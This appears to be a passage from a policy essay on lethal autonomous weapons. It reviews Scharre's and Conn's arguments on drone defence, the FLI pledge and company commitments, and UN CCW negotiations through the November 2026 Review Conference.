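Scharre said something similar in his final answer, which CNAS dates to 2 February 2018. He wrote that people who agree on what is technologically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, and that such disagreements have "as much to do with sociology, politics, and how human institutions react" as with science and engineering. He also had new evidence from the previous few weeks, when attackers had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. In the passage that CNAS shared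 with a US defence information service, he predicted larger attacks of this kind with more autonomous drones, and eventually swarms. He still thought such attackers were unlikely to reach a scale that would count as mass destruction.

### Does an attacker need to succeed only once?

Conn returned to the question of defence a year later, in the Future of Life Institute podcast of April 2019. She said that everyone seems to think they can defend themselves against these weapons, "and you just can't". She compared the attacker to a hacker, who has to succeed only once, while the defender has to stop every attempt. She added that attackers only need to keep their own software up to date, whereas defenders have to prepare for every way the technology might change.

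Suppose someone launches 100 drones at a senator, and any one of them is enough to kill. The defence stops each drone with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At least one drone therefore gets through about 63% of the time, so the senator will probably die.

If each of the 100 drones is instead hunting a different person, with a 1% chance of getting through, on average one person dies and 99 survive. An attacker who wanted to kill 10,000 people would have to launch a million drones. Conn's comparison is a good argument about assassination but a poor one about mass killing, where the attacker has to succeed thousands of times. The attacker also loses every drone that is caught in a net, whereas a hacker may lose only a few minutes on a failed attempt.

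Her remark about software gives a reason to doubt that the drones would fail independently. If the defence relies on one method of jamming and the attacker finds a way round it, every drone gets through. Suppose the defence has a 99% chance of stopping all 100 drones and a 1% chance of stopping none. The expected number that get through is still one, but there is now a 1% chance of a hundred deaths. This makes the senator much safer but gives a city more to fear. The risk of every drone getting through is also the best reason for Scharre's layers, provided that they work differently enough that one trick cannot defeat them all.

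Conn was wrong to say that nobody can defend themselves, since a defence that saves ninety-nine people in a hundred is well worth having. Nicholas Weaver, who shares her fear that such weapons are coming, drew a more useful conclusion on the website Lawfare. He called defence a "hard research problem" and wanted governments to start funding the research immediately. He thought part of the difficulty was that police cannot carry secret military equipment in their cars or spread it over a city.

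### The assumptions after years of drone warfare

DSHR's Blog's *Drones* (2024) concluded in December 2024 that the war in Ukraine had not yet produced slaughterbots but had taken "giant steps toward them". The biggest step was that precision strikes had become 10 to 100 times cheaper and were within reach of armed groups and even individuals. By July 2026, according to Choussat (2026), most of the necessary technology existed, and fist-sized aircraft and machines able to track people were already at the front. The Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years looks far too long.

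Choussat still writes of the "looming arrival" of miniature autonomous weapons. In his account, the necessary technologies exist in separate products, some of them reconnaissance drones and others semi-autonomous weapons, but no army has combined them into a drone like the film's. In 2017 Russell guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce a mass-market version in less than two years. Three years after the film, a sceptic commenting on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that nobody was publicly developing such drones. Russell may well have been right about the engineering, since he was describing what a government could do if it tried. Scharre's view of whether governments would want to has held up better so far. Armies mostly need to destroy vehicles, guns and soldiers in trenches, and a drone that looks for a particular face is of little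 use for that.

Scharre's confidence in defences has held up less well. Precision strikes could hardly have become so cheap if jammers and nets stopped nearly every small drone, and Choussat still lists the limits of counter-drone technology among the reasons for alarm. Chicken wire may stop a biscuit-sized drone, but armed groups can already buy larger ones.

Terrorists don't have to steal drones either. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* identifies three kinds that terrorists might learn to use from the war: modified consumer quadcopters, small attack drones piloted through an onboard camera, and long-range attack drones like the Iranian Shahed. DJI alone has about 70% of the global drone market, which supports Scharre's view that the basic technology is too common to withhold. Scharre also asks whether governments can keep weapons from terrorists, but some governments don't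 want to keep the more powerful drones from them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* notes that Hezbollah already gets drones from Iran.

Another commenter in the same discussion gives a reason to doubt the film's wave of coordinated massacres. They argue that terrorists in the style of Islamic State like truck attacks and mass stabbings because they are simple, and a swarm is not. Someone replies that a truck, unlike a drone, has to get across the border first, so a well-supplied group facing a guarded frontier might prefer drones. Hezbollah fits that description, but it is an organised force with state backing, and the film's anonymous killers would need similar backing to attack on the scale shown.

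## Did the pledge and the UN talks bring a ban closer?

FLI used the pledge to try to reduce the number of engineers and companies willing to work on lethal autonomous weapons, since an arsenal of tens of thousands of autonomous drones needs both. Tegmark announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. Its signers promise not to develop, make, trade or use these weapons, and not to support anyone who does. The pledge commits the signers themselves, while the letters of 2015 and 2017 had asked governments to act.

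Conn (2018) explained in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that the pledge doesn't cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons, since "lethal" implies killing a human. This is clearer than the 2015 letter, which opposed "offensive" weapons and left doubt about whether that included the Korean sentry gun. Under Conn's definition, the pledge covers a gun that decides by itself to shoot people at a border, even if its purpose is defensive, but not a gun that shoots down missiles.

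Because the pledge makes an exception for human control, signers may still build software that finds and ranks targets as long as a person approves each strike. Walsh, who helped organise the pledge, told Conn that "pretty much the same algorithms" let a car avoid pedestrians and a drone track fighters. A company could therefore keep its promise and still supply most of the parts for an autonomous weapon.

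At the launch, Conn counted over 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries as signatories. By 4 September her count had risen to 240 organisations and nearly 3,100 people. Many of the organisations she named were unlikely to ever make weapons, such as University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation and the Swedish AI Society. Clearpath Robotics had more to lose. According to Asaro, it was the largest supplier of robots to the Canadian military, and its engineers had refused to let armies use their machines as autonomous weapons.

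### Whether stigma holds companies to their word

Conn's announcement mentions no inspections or penalties, so the pledge depends on signers' consciences and on public shame. Bengio, who signed it, told the Guardian that week that shame can be enough. He said American companies stopped making landmines even though the United States never joined the treaty against them. But he credited international treaties as well as public shaming, and in 2018 there was no treaty on autonomous weapons. Walsh and Docherty expected a treaty to produce the stigma, but FLI was trying to create it before there was one.

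Campaigners had just had a success at Google. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in US military drone footage. Almost 1,200 academics signed a letter supporting them. Asaro, who helped with the academics' letter, told Conn that Google had agreed not to renew the contract. The company also promised not to design AI for weapons. That promise went further than FLI's pledge, which would have allowed Maven because people still chose the targets.

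In February 2025, less than seven years after promising not to develop AI for weapons, Google removed the promise from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the FLI pledge, co-wrote the company post explaining the new principles, which called for companies and governments to work together on AI that supports national security. This did not break the pledge. Google DeepMind and individual employees such as Jeff Dean had signed it, but Conn did not list Google itself, and a company can do a great deal of military work without building a weapon that kills without a human decision. Still, the stigma around AI weapons had weakened at the company where protest had achieved the most.

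Elon Musk signed the pledge as an individual, and in July 2025 his company xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. A contract for general-purpose AI does not show that xAI builds lethal autonomous weapons, but the pledge includes no way for outsiders to check whether it does.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic, an AI company founded after the pledge, asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In response to the Pentagon's ultimatum, Tegmark said that people's safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write such limits into law.

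### What Conn reported from Geneva

In a September 2018 Metro article, Conn wrote that most countries at the UN talks strongly wanted to move from discussion to an outcome. Many had called for a treaty to ban the weapons, guarantee meaningful human control, or both, while others preferred a political declaration. She accused a few countries of "obfuscating the process", especially Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia.

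Conn's list includes South Korea and Australia but not France or the United Kingdom, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had listed among the states rejecting any new law. The lists use different criteria, since a government can slow a meeting without openly rejecting a treaty. But she did not describe what South Korea or Australia had done, so readers had to rely on her judgment.

She was also generous in counting China among the 26 countries that supported "some type of ban". Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Conn on the Future of Life Institute's July 2018 podcast that China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development or production, so the campaign put an asterisk beside China's name. Walsh could not tell whether China was serious or just being disruptive.

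A ban on use alone may be worth more than it seems. Scharre pointed out in the same podcast that the European powers entered the Second World War with tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Such restraint is risky, though, because every side keeps the weapon ready.

Wareham thought that if governments agreed at the end of 2018 to negotiate a treaty, they could finish it in 2019. Persuading them to start negotiating was slower. She added that the talks so far had totaled only about five weeks over four years.

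### Scharre's conditions for a lasting ban

Conn, who supported a ban, asked Scharre what makes one succeed. He had compared attempts to control weapons from ancient India onwards and found enough successes and failures for either side to pick examples that supported its case. A few conditions seemed to affect whether a ban succeeded.

A ban needs a clear line. In the Second World War, the European powers kept to the rule against using gas on each other but broke the rule against bombing cities. Germany at first ordered its air force to attack only military targets in Britain. Then a bomber strayed off course and hit central London, Churchill ordered an attack on Berlin, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A rule that permits a weapon against some targets can collapse after one error. Scharre therefore doubted that armies would keep to a treaty allowing autonomous weapons only outside populated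 areas.

The weapon's military value also has to be low compared with the horror it causes. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical ones, but most countries have given up only the chemical ones, because nuclear weapons seem much more useful to the states that have them. Finally, a ban is easier when few countries have the technology, so that few need to agree.

Lethal autonomous weapons do badly on at least two of these conditions. Scharre could not name a single cutoff between a homing missile and an autonomous weapon, and cheap drones are available to almost everyone. The military value of autonomous weapons was harder to judge in 2018. Scharre thought people exaggerated some of it, but that militaries would want the weapons in certain situations.

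He put little weight on whether an agreement is legally binding. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and have sometimes kept to unwritten limits. He thought the UN debate had started badly by asking whether to have a treaty, because many countries became firmly opposed before they knew what they were opposing. He would have started with the role people should play in decisions to kill, and decided later "what kind of piece of paper" to write it on.

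Scharre also doubted that campaigners could win through humanitarian pressure. Great powers drove most earlier bans, usually because they feared a rival's advantage or a danger to their own forces. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions were exceptions, but those campaigners could point to people whom the weapons were killing and maiming every day. The harm from autonomous weapons was still hypothetical. He thought that telling the major powers their weapons would break the law of war was not "a winning argument".

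### How the other guests answered him

Conn interviewed her guests separately and raised Scharre's point about great powers only with Wareham and Docherty. But the other guests made comments relevant to his conditions.

Moyes proposed to address the unclear line by limiting how long and over how large an area a weapon may search, so that a commander can foresee what it is likely to hit. He tied this to existing law, which gives commanders duties for each "attack". If one launch covers a huge area for many hours, the commander cannot judge the likely harm, and those duties lose their meaning. The proposal gives negotiators a reason to draw a line and a way to argue about where it goes, but it doesn't specify the number of minutes or kilometres, which Scharre had found so hard to set when he wrote guidance at the Pentagon for weapons developers.

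Docherty thought the lack of a detailed definition mattered less, because negotiators usually settle the definition last. She also had a good counterexample to the claim that a campaign needs victims. States banned blinding lasers in advance, and her research found that they did so partly out of moral revulsion and fear of an arms race. But that treaty took away only one way of injuring soldiers. A ban on autonomous weapons would require armies to give up much more, because autonomy can make many kinds of weapon more useful.

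When Conn asked about the two routes to a treaty, Docherty replied that humanitarian and security motives often work together, as they did for chemical weapons. Wareham saw the absence of victims as an opportunity, since diplomats rarely get to debate the ethics of a weapon before it spreads. She also described a divide between military powers with money to invest in autonomy and the many countries that asked what the point was. This resembles Scharre's worry, because the countries easiest to persuade were not the ones likely to build the weapons.

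Asaro said surveys showed broad public opposition, and he warned of arms races and regional instability. Walsh had argued on a visit to South Korea that autonomous weapons would make the country less safe, because North Korea could get them much more easily than it got nuclear weapons. An attack would also be hard to trace, because no radio signal would lead back to a base. Scharre thought this sort of argument had moved great powers in the past. Walsh's argument does not seem to have persuaded South Korea, whose diplomats were still resisting binding rules in 2026.

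### The experts' report of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts finished three years of work early on 5 September 2026. Its task was to draft a "set of elements of an instrument", which is fairly close to Scharre's recommendation to settle the content first and the legal form later. On 1 September, Docherty had told the meeting that the draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations was a valuable framework, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

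The United States and Russia then cut the draft heavily. Their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed a requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and another that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The report also lost its references to ethics, to the design and development of the weapons, and to tracing how a system had reached its decision.

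The cut to human review matters because armies already use AI to choose targets very fast. On the first day of its war with Iran, the US military picked out almost 1,000 targets with the help of an Anthropic chatbot, according to the Post. That is about one every minute and a half. The Pentagon is also revising its directive on autonomous weapons, after President Trump ordered an update in June.

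Another change narrowed the rules from international law in general to the law of war, which would leave out the human rights law that governs police. Abdul Rahim had worried about this gap in Conn's 2019 podcast.

These cuts count against Scharre's explanation that countries resist mainly because they do not want to sign a treaty. The two powers objected to the content in September even though no one was signing anything, but they may have been thinking of the treaty that could follow.

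The report kept a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and 76 states now supported negotiating. Seventy of them were voting members of the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties.

However, it would not have produced the ban Conn wanted. Even before the September cuts, the draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as Moyes's organisation, Article 36, complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Article 36 supported negotiations but did not expect to fix this soon. Support for a treaty had grown among states partly because the proposed treaty required less, so the 76 states that supported negotiations in 2026 are not directly comparable with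 the 26 that supported a ban in 2018.

Later that month, FLI pressed for negotiations at a forum in New York that it sponsored with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials there called on states to start work on a legally binding instrument at the CCW's Review Conference in November.

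### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to Geneva with a proposal to start negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules, but the main events also appear in press reports.

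Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other states continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

By Thursday evening every important part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. During Friday night the treaty's supporters accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements in place of a "protocol". At about two in the morning the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both wordings. By half past three the supporters had given them up, and the text said that states would "elaborate" an instrument.

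They announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. A group of experts will report in 2028, and the states can decide then whether any of its rules will be binding. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). She has a point, since the members have now agreed to produce a text of some kind, which they had not done in 2018. On Scharre's view, it may not matter much if the text is non-binding. But he thought clarity mattered a great deal, and the states had also removed the only words that committed them to prohibiting anything.

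### Conn's list eight years later

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that two EU diplomats told Politico which other governments had resisted binding rules. Before the conference, Lex International had also named India among the main opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

| State | On Conn's 2018 list? | Reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
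| Russia | Yes | Objected to the agenda and to the word "negotiate"; helped cut the September report |
| United States | Yes | Proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines; helped cut the September report |
| South Korea | Yes | Resisted binding rules |
| Israel | Yes | Resisted binding rules |
| Australia | Yes | Not named in these accounts |
| United Kingdom, Japan, Turkey | No | Resisted binding rules |
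| India | No | Opposed negotiations, according to Lex International |

Four of the five states Conn named were still resisting a treaty, so her list has remained mostly accurate. Nobody singled out Australia, the fifth, but that does not show that it had come to support a treaty. Her most doubtful omission was the United Kingdom, which the campaign had already listed as an opponent in 2018.

France's position has moved the furthest. In 2018 it rejected negotiations on any new law. It later joined Germany and 40 other states in saying the draft rules were ready for negotiation, and in November it wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

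Scharre's doubt about humanitarian pressure now looks about half right. Campaigners won over a majority of the CCW's members, though they could point to few deaths that lethal autonomous weapons had certainly caused. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures quoted by NPR, but people still controlled them, so these deaths are not clear evidence against full autonomy. But the pressure did not persuade Russia or the United States, and under the consensus rule either could block the other members.

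FLI responded to the conference by writing "We must take the issue elsewhere" in the headline of its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). A treaty outside the CCW would not need Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to join it. Conn had asked about this problem in FLI's *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* (2017), when states were about to adopt a treaty against nuclear weapons without the countries that have them. Moyes answered that such a treaty changes the legal background and makes it easier to pressure states that don't join.

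Landmines are an encouraging precedent for a ban if Bengio is right about American manufacturers, but nuclear weapons are a discouraging one, because the states that have them value them too highly to give them up. Scharre's comparison of military value with horror suggests that whether states ban lethal autonomous weapons will depend largely on how useful armies find them. The longer states wait to agree on a ban, the more armies will have built their plans around these weapons.
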